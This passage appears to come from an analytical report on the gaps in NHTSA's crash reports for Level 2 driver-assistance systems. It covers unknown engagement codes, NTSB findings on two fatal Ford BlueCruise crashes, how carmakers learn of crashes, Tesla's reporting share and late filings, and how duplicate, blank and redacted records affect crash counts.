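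Some cars store whether the system was on in other modules or send that information to the manufacturer, but NHTSA warns that many Level 2 systems have limited ability to record such data. If the car has no record, the manufacturer depends on what the driver says. If the driver never mentions the system, the company may have no sign that the crash was reportable, and the crash then appears in none of the three files. The unknowns in the "Other" file include only crashes the company knew enough about to report.

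Drivers are also unreliable witnesses. Some will blame the car to avoid blame themselves, while others will not mention a system they were supposed to be supervising. Many will not remember which mode the car was in.

### What the recorders captured in two fatal crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules for carmakers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which investigators found large gaps in the data, even though they had far more of it than a manufacturer normally gets.

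Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. On February 24, 2024, one hit a stationary Honda on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Data from both Fords showed no braking or evasive steering before impact.

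Each Ford had three modules that could store crash data and belonged to two of Ford's programs for collecting data wirelessly.

| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, with the event data recorder | Last 5 seconds of speed, pedals and steering; no BlueCruise status | Same |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds of the driver's gaze, and one photograph | Same |
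| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | Last 2 seconds, showing hands-free mode on |
| Wireless data on driving and BlueCruise | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Wireless data on driver attention | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact, in hands-free mode |

The San Antonio police and the Pennsylvania State Police could read the airbag modules themselves. The modules met the federal requirements and also held some data on automatic emergency braking, which Ford had chosen to include. But the police could not determine from the modules whether BlueCruise was on.

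The BlueCruise module recorded whether the system was on in the Philadelphia crash, but the same type of module recorded nothing in San Antonio. Ford suggested that the San Antonio car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why the data was missing. Other evidence suggested that BlueCruise was on. The driver told police that it was, and wireless data showed an alert to look at the road, of a type used in hands-free mode, 8 seconds before impact. The driver-monitoring module had also saved a recording, which it does only while BlueCruise is engaged.

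The Philadelphia data show the difference between the order's test and the one IIHS wants. The last wireless record had the car in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact. That alone would make the crash reportable, because 23 seconds is inside the order's window. It would not show whether the driver had taken over in those 23 seconds, and investigators needed the module in the wrecked car to rule that out.

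They were also somewhat lucky to have the wireless record, because Ford collects the attention data from a limited number of randomly selected cars, and owners can opt out of data sharing.

Ford technicians helped retrieve and decrypt the data from the cars, and for the driver-monitoring module they used a tool that is not sold commercially. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's support, neither NTSB investigators nor the local police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Few people would make that effort for a crash whose worst injury was a broken wrist. Ford told the NTSB that it judges most of the incidents it hears about to be irrelevant because BlueCruise was not in use, and that only about 8 to 14 percent need further investigation.

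The drivers were right about whether the system was on but less reliable on other points. The Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive" and she was going no faster than 64 mph, about 8 mph below the recorded speed. The San Antonio driver told Ford he was definitely paying attention to the road, but the monitoring data showed him looking at it for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash.

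### The recommendation on event data recorders

After these investigations, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA amend Part 563 so that the recorders in all new Level 2-capable passenger cars store data about the system. The minimum data would include whether the system was available, whether it was engaged, whether the car refused an attempt to activate it, alerts to the driver, and system faults. Recording refused attempts would help companies apply the General Order, which counts a refused attempt as engagement.

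The NTSB had been asking for something similar since 2017, after it investigated a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It also wanted manufacturers then to report the miles driven with the systems on, which would have supplied the missing denominator. In 2026 it closed those recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and replaced them with new ones that do not ask for mileage. The US Department of Transportation and NHTSA had planned a first step toward adding automation data to the recorder rule, but NHTSA dropped that plan in 2025.

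European Union rules already go further, requiring recorders to store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. The rules do not name partial automation, but the NTSB reads them as covering adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which together make up a Level 2 system. A 30-second recording would also match the General Order's window.

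The NTSB's proposal would solve much of the problem for future cars, but not for the millions already on the road. Someone would also still have to read the recorder, and the General Order does not require manufacturers to check it. NHTSA would need to extend the recording time for the new data beyond 20 seconds, or engagement early in the reporting window would still go unrecorded.

### How far unknowns widen an estimate

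Texas has police record the SAE level of vehicles in crashes. Goodall (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*, reports that police recorded some automation in 4,645 vehicles between March 2023 and July 2024. They coded 41 percent of these as Level 1, 11 percent as Level 2, and 48 percent as unknown. The large unknown share makes the other two percentages hard to interpret.

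In round numbers, that is 1,904 vehicles at Level 1, 511 at Level 2 and 2,230 unknown. If none of the unknown vehicles was really at Level 2, the Level 2 share is 11 percent. If all of them were, it is (511 + 2,230) / 4,645, or 59 percent. The true share can be anywhere in between:

known Level 2 / all vehicles ≤ true share ≤ (known Level 2 + unknown) / all vehicles

The distance between the two limits always equals the unknown share, here 48 percentage points, so more data alone would not shrink it. With 4,645 vehicles, the random error on the 11 percent figure is less than one point either way, much smaller than the uncertainty from the unknown codes.

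An analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the unknowns. If a fraction q of them were at Level 2, the true share is 0.11 + 0.48q.

| Assumed Level 2 fraction among the unknowns | Resulting Level 2 share |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 21%, the same as among vehicles with a known level | 21% |
| Half | 35% |
| All | 59% |

Dropping the unknowns is the same as choosing the second row, even though the calculation appears to involve no assumption. It gives 511 / (511 + 1,904), or 21 percent.

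Even the range from 11 to 59 percent depends on the police having coded the known vehicles correctly, and it covers only the 0.23 percent of vehicles in crashes for which they recorded some automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, estimated that about 4 percent of the US fleet had both adaptive cruise control and lane centering in 2022. The populations are not identical, but the gap suggests that officers often missed the equipment. Goodall judged that police data would not soon support estimates of how common these systems are.

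It is also unclear what the Texas figures measure. Goodall describes automation as "present" in the vehicles, which could mean installed or in use. Pennsylvania's crash form is clearer, but it defines partial automation by the functions *available* at the time of the crash and includes blind-spot detection among them. Neither state's percentage should be treated as the share of crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged.

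### When dropping the unknowns gives the wrong answer

Leaving out unknown cases does little harm to some calculations if the gaps are random. Suppose a fifth of every manufacturer's reports are unknown by chance. The share of crashes that happen at night would still be about right, and so would the ratio between two manufacturers. But any rate per mile would be too low, because it would divide only the remaining crashes by all the miles driven.

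Unknown codes are unlikely to be random, since they depend on what each car records. Suppose Makers C and D each have 100 crashes with the system engaged in 200 million engaged miles, and both report every crash. C's cars transmit the system's status, so C codes 95 crashes as "ADAS" and 5 as unknown. D relies more on its customers for this information and codes 60 as "ADAS" and 40 as unknown. If the unknowns are left out, C has 0.475 crashes per million engaged miles and D has 0.30. D's crash rate appears 37 percent lower, although the true rate is 0.50 for both.

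Reporting each rate as a range that allows for the unknown cases prevents this mistake. C's rate lies between 0.475 and 0.50, and D's between 0.30 and 0.50. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from these data which system has the lower rate. If D had filed only 70 reports, with 60 of them coded "ADAS", its range would be 0.30 to 0.35. D would then have the lower rate however the unknown cases turned out, provided that the known codes were correct and both makers had reported all their crashes.

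Crash severity can distort the results in either direction. A violent crash may destroy a module or kill the only person who knew whether the system was on. Suppose a manufacturer reports 200 crashes, 20 of them fatal, and knows whether the system was on in half of the fatal crashes and 90 percent of the others. Excluding the unknowns leaves 172 crashes, 10 of them fatal, so the fatal share appears to be 6 percent instead of 10 percent. But fatal crashes also attract investigators with special tools, as the two Ford crashes did. If the manufacturer knew the status in all 20 fatal crashes and only 60 percent of the rest, the fatal share would be 16 percent. The charts don't show which effect is larger.

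The unknowns can also distort trends. If a manufacturer had 100 reportable crashes every year, but better data from its cars cut the unknowns from 40 to 10, NHTSA's charts would show its crashes rising from 60 to 90, a 50% increase, even though the total had not changed.

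## Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

Some crashes don't appear in any of NHTSA's files, even as reports coded "unknown", because the manufacturer never received notice of them and so had no duty to report them.

### How notice arrives

Hearing about a crash does not always oblige a manufacturer to report it. If a customer calls to complain that the car steered itself into a guardrail, but doesn't mention airbags or injuries, the manufacturer does not yet have notice of a reportable crash.

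The definition of notice, which NHTSA reprinted in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), has one exclusion. A company does not have to report a crash that it knows about only from another company's General Order report, unless it has something to add. In practice, the main sources of notice are these:

- telematics, meaning data that the car sends to its manufacturer over a wireless connection;
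- complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits;
- news stories and social media posts, if someone at the company sees them;
- police officers who ask the company for help;
- federal investigators, and complaints that drivers have sent to NHTSA;
- the company's own employees, including its test drivers.

The NTSB reviewed the Level 2 records from July 2021 to December 2025 for its March 2026 report on the two fatal Ford crashes. About 74 percent of the reports came from telematics and about 12 percent from complaints and claims. Media, field reports, police and testing each accounted for less than 3 percent. These percentages cover only the crashes that companies found, so they are weak evidence of how companies would have learned of the ones they missed.

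A crash can reach the manufacturer by several routes, and one is enough. If the routes work independently, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each one brings in a given crash, the chance that the company hears of it is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose a manufacturer learns of 7 percent of its reportable crashes through complaints, 2 percent through the media, and 1 percent through police and investigators. If these sources are independent, together they reveal about 10 percent of the crashes. Adding telematics that independently catches 89 percent raises the total to about 90 percent. Real sources overlap more than this, because a violent crash is more likely to trigger an alert from the car, a news story and a lawsuit.

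### Two makers with the same crashes

In an invented example, Makers E and F each have 100 reportable crashes in 200 million engaged miles, a true rate of 0.50 crashes per million miles. E has the telematics just described and F does not. Both report every crash they hear about.

| | Maker E | Maker F |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the maker hears about | 90 | 10 |
| Apparent rate per million engaged miles | 0.45 | 0.05 |

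E's system appears nine times as dangerous as F's. Even if F's system were four times as dangerous as E's, F would have 400 crashes but file only 40 reports, fewer than half as many as E.

Low detection can also make severe crashes a larger share of a maker's reports. Suppose four of each maker's 100 crashes are fatal. E hears about all four and 86 of the others, so about 4 percent of its reports involve fatal crashes. F hears about three of its four fatal crashes, because these attract police and reporters, but only seven of the other 96, so its share is 30 percent. Both makers had the same number of fatal and nonfatal crashes, but a reader of the file might conclude that F's system crashes less often and more severely.

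Unreported crashes also make the records less useful for spotting defects early. Suppose a defect causes five similar crashes and NHTSA's staff need to see three before they notice a pattern. They have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least three if the cars are Maker E's, but less than a 1 percent chance if they are Maker F's.

### The NTSB's count by manufacturer

The real counts are even more lopsided than the invented ones. From July 2021 to December 2025, the NTSB found the following:

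| Manufacturers | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| Nine manufacturers | Fewer than 10 each |
| Eight manufacturers | 10 to 31 each |
| One manufacturer | 60 |
| One manufacturer | 99 |
| Tesla | 2,439 |

Tesla filed about 85 percent of the reports, so the total must be around 2,870. The other 19 manufacturers filed roughly 430 between them in four and a half years. NHTSA estimates that about 43 companies make Level 2 vehicles, so more than half may never have filed a report, unless the two agencies group brands differently. The total for the whole period is also far below the 3,704 reports that NHTSA now expects each year. Either filings rose sharply toward the end of the period or in 2026, or the agencies counted differently.

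Tesla's share of Level 2 cars is far below 85 percent. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a collaboration between NHTSA and carmakers. The study did not include Tesla, but it covered Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Stellantis, Subaru and Toyota, which together represent about 80 percent of the US passenger fleet. Of their model year 2023 vehicles, 68 percent had adaptive cruise control and 54 percent had lane centering. Cars with lane centering also have adaptive cruise control, so 54 percent had both components of a Level 2 system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's figure for that model year is lower, about a third, possibly because it covers a different set of vehicles.

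If the nine companies also make 80 percent of the nearly 16 million vehicles sold in a year, 54 percent of their output is about 7 million Level 2 cars from one model year. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed a long investigation of Tesla's Level 2 system, gives a population of 2.03 million Teslas built up to December 2023. Even if that number had doubled by the end of 2025, and the other manufacturers had no Level 2 cars except those 7 million, a rough calculation shows that Tesla would still have filed nearly ten times as many reports per car as they did. Both assumptions make Tesla's reports per car look lower relative to everyone else's.

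The NTSB accepted that differences between the systems might contribute to the gap, but thought its size suggested another cause. Telematics was the source for 83 percent of Tesla's reports, and Tesla filed 95 percent of all telematics-based reports. The NTSB concluded that the other manufacturers were probably missing crashes, and its best evidence for this came from Ford's case.

### How Ford found out

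Ford told the NTSB that it looks for crashes through its insurance service program, NHTSA's complaints database, vehicle telematics, the news media and other sources such as social media. At least 92 percent of the incidents it screens for relevance come through the insurance program. Ford could easily miss a crash if the driver deals only with another insurer.

By the end of 2025 this process had produced 35 reports.

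| Source | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| **Total** | **17** | **18** | **35** |

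Even the count of two telematics reports overstates how many customer crashes Ford detected through its wireless data. One report concerned an F-150 pickup that Ford was using to test an automation system still in development. According to the description in the other, the driver told Ford about the crash. Unless some of the 11 unknowns came from telematics, Ford had not detected any customer's crash through its wireless data in four and a half years.

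Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, 2024, 13 days after it happened. The Ford's driver had written about it on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford staff monitor. Ford obtained the police report and reported the crash to NHTSA the next day. If the driver had not posted about the crash, Ford might not have learned of it until a lawyer or an investigator called.

Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash 32 days after it happened, although the driver had told police at the scene that her car was in "auto drive". On April 2, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the board had any experience with BlueCruise, which prompted the NTSB to call Ford two days later.

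Ford's 911 Assist uses the driver's phone to call emergency services after a crash. In the Philadelphia crash, it began dialing about two seconds after the impact and completed the call about seven minutes later, after several attempts. In the San Antonio crash, it made no call. The system is off by default, and nobody could establish whether the driver had turned it on.

Ford's servers received data from the emergency call in Philadelphia, but that data included nothing about BlueCruise. A separate data program had recorded that the car was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the impact. Together, that record and the airbag information from the call would have shown that the crash was reportable. Ford had designed neither program to identify reportable crashes, and apparently nobody connected the two until the NTSB called. The definition of notice covers information that a company has "received",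 but it is unclear whether that includes data on its servers that no employee has looked at.

### Is it underreporting, or is it Tesla?

Ford's experience shows that a large manufacturer can take weeks to learn of serious crashes, so it probably never learns of some less serious ones. But missed crashes may not explain most of the gap in reported crashes between Tesla and other manufacturers. Tesla's customers may use their system more, use it in riskier places, or have a system that is more dangerous per mile. All else equal, a tenfold gap could come from four times the use and 2.5 times the share of crashes detected, or from five times the use and twice the risk per mile.

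The NTSB's percentages allow a partial test of whether telematics explains the gap. If it does, the gap should mostly disappear among crashes that manufacturers heard about in other ways. The numbers are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Source of report | Tesla | 19 other manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics | 2,020 | 105 |
| Everything else | 420 | 325 |
| Total | 2,439 | 430 |

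Tesla filed 5.7 times as many reports as the other 19 combined, but only 1.3 times as many from sources other than telematics. Leaving out telematics cuts the ratio by a factor of about four, whatever the size of the fleets. Under the generous fleet assumptions above, Tesla's reports per car drop from nearly ten times the others' rate to about twice.

That probably exaggerates the effect. Without telematics, Tesla would still have heard about some of those 2,020 crashes from customers, so its count from other sources would have been higher than 420. But when a customer complains, Tesla can often use the car's data to confirm that the system was on. A manufacturer without such data may set a similar complaint aside, so some of the difference in the "everything else" row could also come from differences in detection.

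Fatal crashes offer another check, since they are harder to miss. If Ford hears mainly about its worst crashes, a larger share of its reports should involve a death, as with Maker F. Three of Ford's 35 reports did, or 9 percent. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer account of the Tesla investigation, 14 of the 510 crashes that Tesla reported between August 2022 and August 2023 were fatal, or 3 percent. Underreporting by Ford would produce a difference in this direction, but the comparison rests on three crashes. If Ford's true share were the same as Tesla's, chance would produce three or more fatal crashes among 35 about 7 percent of the time. The difference could also arise because Ford's hands-free mode works only on certain highways, where crashes happen at high speed.

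Some evidence that Tesla's system carried extra risk does not depend on counting crash reports, so Tesla's better detection of crashes cannot explain it. NHTSA compared Autopilot's design with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on driver attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver corrected Autopilot's steering by hand, the automatic steering switched off, while other systems paused and resumed. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which drivers seemed to have accidentally switched it off this way. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings.

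Where people drive also affects how many crashes are reported. Of the 510 crashes, NHTSA put 60 in a separate category for "FSD Beta", a Tesla system that drivers could also use on city streets. But the other 450 are more than the 19 other manufacturers reported in four and a half years, so city driving with FSD Beta cannot be the main reason for Tesla's higher count.

The NTSB stresses the missing reports from other manufacturers, whereas NHTSA wrote in 2024 that telematics does "not fully account" for the difference between Tesla and its competitors. Both are probably right. The other manufacturers are almost certainly missing crashes, and telematics looks like a major reason for the gap. How much of the remainder comes from greater use and how much from higher risk can't be determined from the records, because they don't include the miles driven with the systems engaged.

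### What Tesla's telematics misses

Tesla's count is incomplete too. NHTSA found that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, and the agency's review identified crashes that telematics had not reported to the company. A car can send an alert only if it has a cellular signal and its antenna survives the impact, so Tesla may not learn of a crash that happens on a remote road or crushes the antenna unless somebody reports it.

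The trigger matters more. Tesla largely receives crash data only when a small explosive charge in the car has fired, to inflate an airbag, tighten a seat belt or raise the hood to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla's telematics must catch a larger share than that of the crashes it has to report, because an airbag deployment is itself one of the criteria. But several kinds of reportable crash may trigger nothing in the Tesla:

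- another driver hits the Tesla from behind, and a passenger goes to a hospital with a neck injury;
- the Tesla clips a cyclist at low speed;
- the Tesla pushes another car into a truck, and only the other car's airbags deploy.

Tesla can still learn about these crashes from customers or the police. Most of the companies that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims to learn about crashes.

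NHTSA could estimate how many crashes telematics misses by comparing it with another source. Suppose customers tell Tesla about 200 reportable crashes, and telematics separately detected 140 of them. Telematics would then detect about 70 percent of the crashes that customers complain about. The share is probably lower for other crashes, because people complain more about serious crashes, which are also more likely to set off an airbag. Still, the 70 percent would be a measured detection probability, which no manufacturer has published. The public files are not enough for this calculation, because it requires every route by which the company heard about each crash.

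### Tesla's late reports

Telematics can also fail because of problems inside the company. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry (AQ25002) into Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). The rules then in force required Tesla to file most of these reports within one or five days of learning about the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others over time. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

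The first version of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated September 25, lists 123 late reports by number, about 5 percent of the incidents Tesla had reported by the end of the year. NHTSA asked for the date Tesla first had notice of each crash, and for a history of outages in Tesla's databases and telematics transmission since August 2021. It also asked about electronic modules in the cars that might have failed to communicate even without crash damage.

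Whether Tesla broke the rules may depend on when it had notice of the crashes, because the reporting deadline starts then. If Tesla received crash data that its software failed to flag, the question is whether having the data counts as notice. The same question applies in Philadelphia, where Ford also had data that nobody had put together.

NHTSA sent a revised letter on October 10. By then it understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, and that Tesla was reviewing the older data. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished that review and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. A September 2025 newspaper article had described the crash, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver.

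The two versions differ on customer complaints. In September, NHTSA said it had received allegations that Tesla was leaving out some crashes that customers had told it about, and demanded a list of any such crashes since August 2021. In its October letter, NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles a complaint or lawsuit that its telematics data does not support. This request is narrower, but it matters because the order covers unverified allegations. A company that reported only the crashes its own data confirmed would omit those its telematics missed, even when customers had complained about them. NHTSA's question does not establish that Tesla does this.

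Tesla sent an initial response on November 21, 2025, the day it was due. With it, Tesla sent a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which asked NHTSA to withhold the parts Tesla had marked as confidential. The request appears to be the latest public filing in the case, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or announced any findings.

Late reports can create false trends. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 reportable crashes every month, and a data fault hides 20 of them each month for six months. Anyone who downloads the crash data during that time sees 30 crashes a month, an apparent drop of 40 percent. The company then fixes the fault and files the 120 missing reports together. A chart by crash date now shows the correct 50 crashes a month, but a chart by filing date still shows the drop, followed by a spike in the month the company filed the missing reports.

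### Proposed remedies

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2-capable passenger cars to have telematics that notifies the manufacturer of crashes meeting the General Order's criteria. The NTSB noted that automatic crash-notification systems such as 911 Assist are already widespread, and that a useful message would need to include only the status of the airbags and seat belts and whether the Level 2 system was on or had recently been on.

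No car can detect every crash that meets the criteria, because it can't detect that a passenger went to a hospital the next morning. A workable rule would probably require the car to send a message after any substantial impact if the system was recently engaged, and leave the company to find out about injuries. This approach would have the same weaknesses as Tesla's telematics, including dead zones and broken antennas.

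*CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the reliance on notice as a significant weakness, because a manufacturer can avoid reports by not collecting crash data. Instead of new equipment, Consumer Reports proposed a wider legal duty, under which any company with the "technical capability to receive data or monitor the performance of its vehicles" would have to identify and report crashes. This could take effect sooner than an equipment rule and would reach cars already on the road. But "technical capability" is vague. Nearly any car with a cellular connection could in principle send crash data, and it is unclear whether a company would have to rewrite its software to make that happen. A manufacturer might also respond by monitoring its cars less.

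NHTSA kept the definition, replying that it already covers information from any source, not only telematics. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company can accept information from every source and still receive very little, and the definition doesn't require it to seek out more.

NHTSA also said it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure companies report what they should. These checks work best for deaths and spectacular crashes. They also depend on somebody having recorded that the system was on, which the police could not confirm on their own in either Ford case.

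The present rules also give manufacturers some incentive not to learn about crashes. Tesla built a system that finds most of its reported crashes, and it now has the highest count in the file and an inquiry into its late reports. Ford did not build such a system, and its 35 reports look good by comparison. A manufacturer that voluntarily added crash notification would report many more crashes and could expect news coverage of the increase. The NTSB's proposal would remove that disincentive by requiring the equipment from every manufacturer, which is a good reason to prefer it, even though the equipment would take years to reach most cars.

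During those years, the counts would be harder to interpret than they are now. Suppose Maker F's new cars detect 90 percent of reportable crashes, its older ones still detect 10 percent, and the total number of crashes stays at 100 a year. F will file 30 reports a year, up from 10, when new cars account for a quarter of its engaged miles, and 50 when they account for half.

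## Duplicate reports, blank fields and changes in the rules

A crash reported to NHTSA can take up one or more rows in the public files, so an analyst has to group the rows by crash before calculating a rate. An early version of the rules, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), required a company to report a Level 2 crash within a day of notice and file an update on the tenth day, even if it had learned nothing new. Almost every such crash should therefore have taken up at least two rows. If the order named both a carmaker and the supplier of its Level 2 system, both had to report, and one crash could fill four rows.

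The current rules produce fewer rows. One company's report is usually enough, and the company updates it only if it gets materially new information on one of nine items, such as the severity of injuries. At the 9 percent update rate that NHTSA expects, a hundred crashes with one reporting company each would fill about 109 rows today, compared with at least 200 in 2022. The row count would fall by about 45 percent even though the number of crashes was the same.

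### From rows to crashes

NHTSA adds several identifiers to the files. The Report ID and Report Version keep track of updates, and the Same Incident ID links reports about the same crash, including reports from different companies. In this invented example, seven rows describe four crashes:

| Row | Report ID | Version | Filed by | Same Incident ID | Worst injury | Actual crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
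| 1 | 501 | 1 | Carmaker | K1 | Unknown | First |
| 2 | 501 | 2 | Carmaker | K2 | Serious | First |
| 3 | 502 | 1 | Supplier | K2 | Unknown | First |
| 4 | 503 | 1 | Carmaker | K3 | Minor | Second |
| 5 | 504 | 1 | Supplier | (blank) | Minor | Second |
| 6 | 505 | 1 | Carmaker | (blank) | None | Third |
| 7 | 506 | 1 | Carmaker | (blank) | Minor | Fourth |

An analyst who cannot see the last column would work as follows:

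1. Combine the Level 2 and "Other" files, both archived and current. A company may have reported a crash in May 2025 and updated the report in July, after NHTSA had started new files.
2. Keep only the highest version of each Report ID. This removes row 1 and leaves six reports. It should lose nothing, because every update must repeat all the required information.
3. Group the remaining reports by Same Incident ID. Rows 2 and 3 become one crash.
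4. Compare the reports that have no Same Incident ID with the others by hand, to find that rows 4 and 5 describe the same crash.

NHTSA warns that when the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong, the Same Incident ID may be missing, inaccurate or different between versions of one report. In the example, the carmaker corrected the number in its update, and the ID changed from K1 to K2. Grouping reports by incident before removing old versions would count that crash twice.

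Blank IDs can make the total too high or too low. An analyst who treats each blank as a separate crash counts five crashes, and one whose software treats all blanks as the same value counts three. Only comparing the reports by hand gives four, and that is difficult with real data. Without the exact date or the full vehicle identification number, and sometimes without the street address and coordinates, the analyst must rely on details such as the month, time, city, model and type of road. NHTSA encourages companies to mention the other report's ID in the narrative, but that helps only if the narrative is public.

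Reports about one crash can also disagree. The supplier in row 3 did not know how badly anyone was hurt, so the carmaker's "Serious" is the better answer. If one company had reported "Minor" and the other "Serious", the analyst would need a rule, such as using the more severe allegation.

Two reports of the same crash are not duplicates if they cover different vehicles, as when two cars using Level 2 systems collide. A rate per vehicle mile should count both vehicles, as the Waymo study did for human drivers. NHTSA's Same Vehicle ID can help distinguish this case from two reports about one car.

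In its guide to the archived files, NHTSA lists further problems with old downloads. Stray characters cut off some narratives in the first release. Until March 2023, some companies, including Kia and Lucid, appeared under more than one name, which could split their totals.

### Blank fields in the first summary

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered 392 Level 2 crashes that 12 companies had reported by May 15, 2022. The agency warned that this figure might still include duplicates it could not match. The companies had reported injury severity for only 98 of the crashes, of which six were fatal and five caused serious injuries.

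Those 11 crashes are 11 percent of the 98 and 3 percent of the 392. As with the unknown engagement codes, the true share depends on the unknown cases. There are 294 of them here, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 78 percent. It is probably near the low end, because deaths are hard to miss, but probably a little above 3 percent, because a carmaker can learn from telematics that an airbag deployed without learning whether anyone was hurt.

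NHTSA left one more fatal crash out of the chart because of a blank field. It counted a crash as Level 2 only if the company had answered "No" to the question "ADS Equipped?", and for this crash the company had not answered. Including it would have raised the number of fatal crashes from six to seven. NHTSA disclosed the omission in a note but did not say how many nonfatal crashes it had excluded for the same reason.

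The chart of crashes by month also left out 25 of the 392 crashes because they had no date or happened before July 2021. Crashes from before the order can be in the files if the company received notice of them later, for example through a 2022 lawsuit over a 2020 crash.

NHTSA also counted 116 collisions with another vehicle, three with pedestrians and one with a cyclist. The remaining 272 crashes involved something else or had no entry, so the share involving pedestrians or cyclists may be higher than the recorded 1 percent. Companies could choose only one object per report, so a car that hit another car and then a cyclist might appear only as a collision between cars.

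### What redaction removes

If a company claims that the version name, the answer about the system's design conditions or the narrative is confidential, NHTSA withholds that item while it considers the claim. A redaction label in the files therefore doesn't mean that NHTSA accepted the claim. Companies are supposed to mark only the confidential passages of a narrative, so a redaction can remove a few words or the whole text.

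Losing the narrative also makes other fields less useful. In the archived files, a company could answer "Other, see Narrative" for the road surface, the lighting, the object the car hit and the car's movement before the crash. Without the narrative, a reader learns only that none of the standard answers fitted.

The bigger loss when a narrative is missing is the sequence of events. The files have no field for whether the system was still on at impact, so the narrative may be the only public evidence that a driver took control 2 seconds before a crash rather than 25. Narratives can also expose coding mistakes, as with the Ford report that listed telematics as its source although the driver had told Ford about the crash. Without narratives, nobody could screen Level 2 reports by reading them, as the researchers did in the Waymo study.

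When the software version is redacted, outsiders can't reliably separate crashes under an old version from those under a new one. If a manufacturer releases an update in March, a later crash could have involved either version, because some owners will install the update late.

Companies may also differ in how much they redact, so the readable narratives may not be typical. Tesla files about 85 percent of Level 2 reports, so its redaction choices largely determine how much outsiders can learn from the narratives.

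### Three amendments and a new set of files

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment only moved reporting to a web form, but the later two changed what the Level 2 records contain.

| In force from | Main changes for Level 2 records |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2021 | Web form replaces PDF form; criteria stay the same |
| May 15, 2023 | New definition of "engaged" expressly includes failed attempts; crashes that meet only the tow-away or airbag criterion are due in five days, without a compulsory ten-day update |
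| June 16, 2025 | Tow-aways no longer count; a vehicle must strike a vulnerable road user; one report per crash is usually enough; routine updates end; new data files begin |

The end of the tow-away criterion removed a category of crashes from the reporting requirement. If a car under Level 2 control hit a guardrail and was towed away, but no airbag deployed and nobody went to a hospital, the manufacturer had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July.

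The change for vulnerable road users is easier to overlook. Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), a pedestrian who wasn't hit still counted as involved if someone alleged that they had contributed to the crash. If a Level 2 car swerved into a wall after a pedestrian stepped into the road, the crash was reportable in 2024, but today it would be reportable only if it met another criterion.

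The NTSB describes the 2025 rules differently in a footnote to its report on the Ford crashes. It lists five criteria, including tow-aways, and writes that a crash meeting any of them must be reported within five days. This is wrong for Level 2, because NHTSA's order, which binds the companies, limits the tow-away criterion to vehicles with an automated driving system. The mistake is understandable, because the order's definition of notice covers both kinds of system and still mentions tow-aways.

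NHTSA also changed how it sorts crashes in its charts. In 2022 it sorted them by the system the car was equipped with, but since the third amendment it has used the system that was engaged. If a car had no ADS and the company did not know whether the Level 2 system was on, the crash would have been in the 2022 charts but would be missing from today's. The fatal crash with the blank field would now be included if the company had reported "ADAS" as the engaged system. So the 392 crashes in the 2022 summary are not directly comparable with a total from the current charts.

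The current Level 2 file starts on June 16, 2025, and earlier ones are in an archive. Anyone who downloads only the current file misses the first four years of reports. The NTSB had to combine the current file and the archive to find Ford's 35 reports.

### Two totals that do not agree

The NTSB's figures imply about 2,870 Level 2 incidents from July 2021 to December 2025, or roughly 640 a year. NHTSA estimates 3,704 reports a year, almost six times as many. NHTSA calls its estimate consistent with the reports it has received, but it did not give their number.

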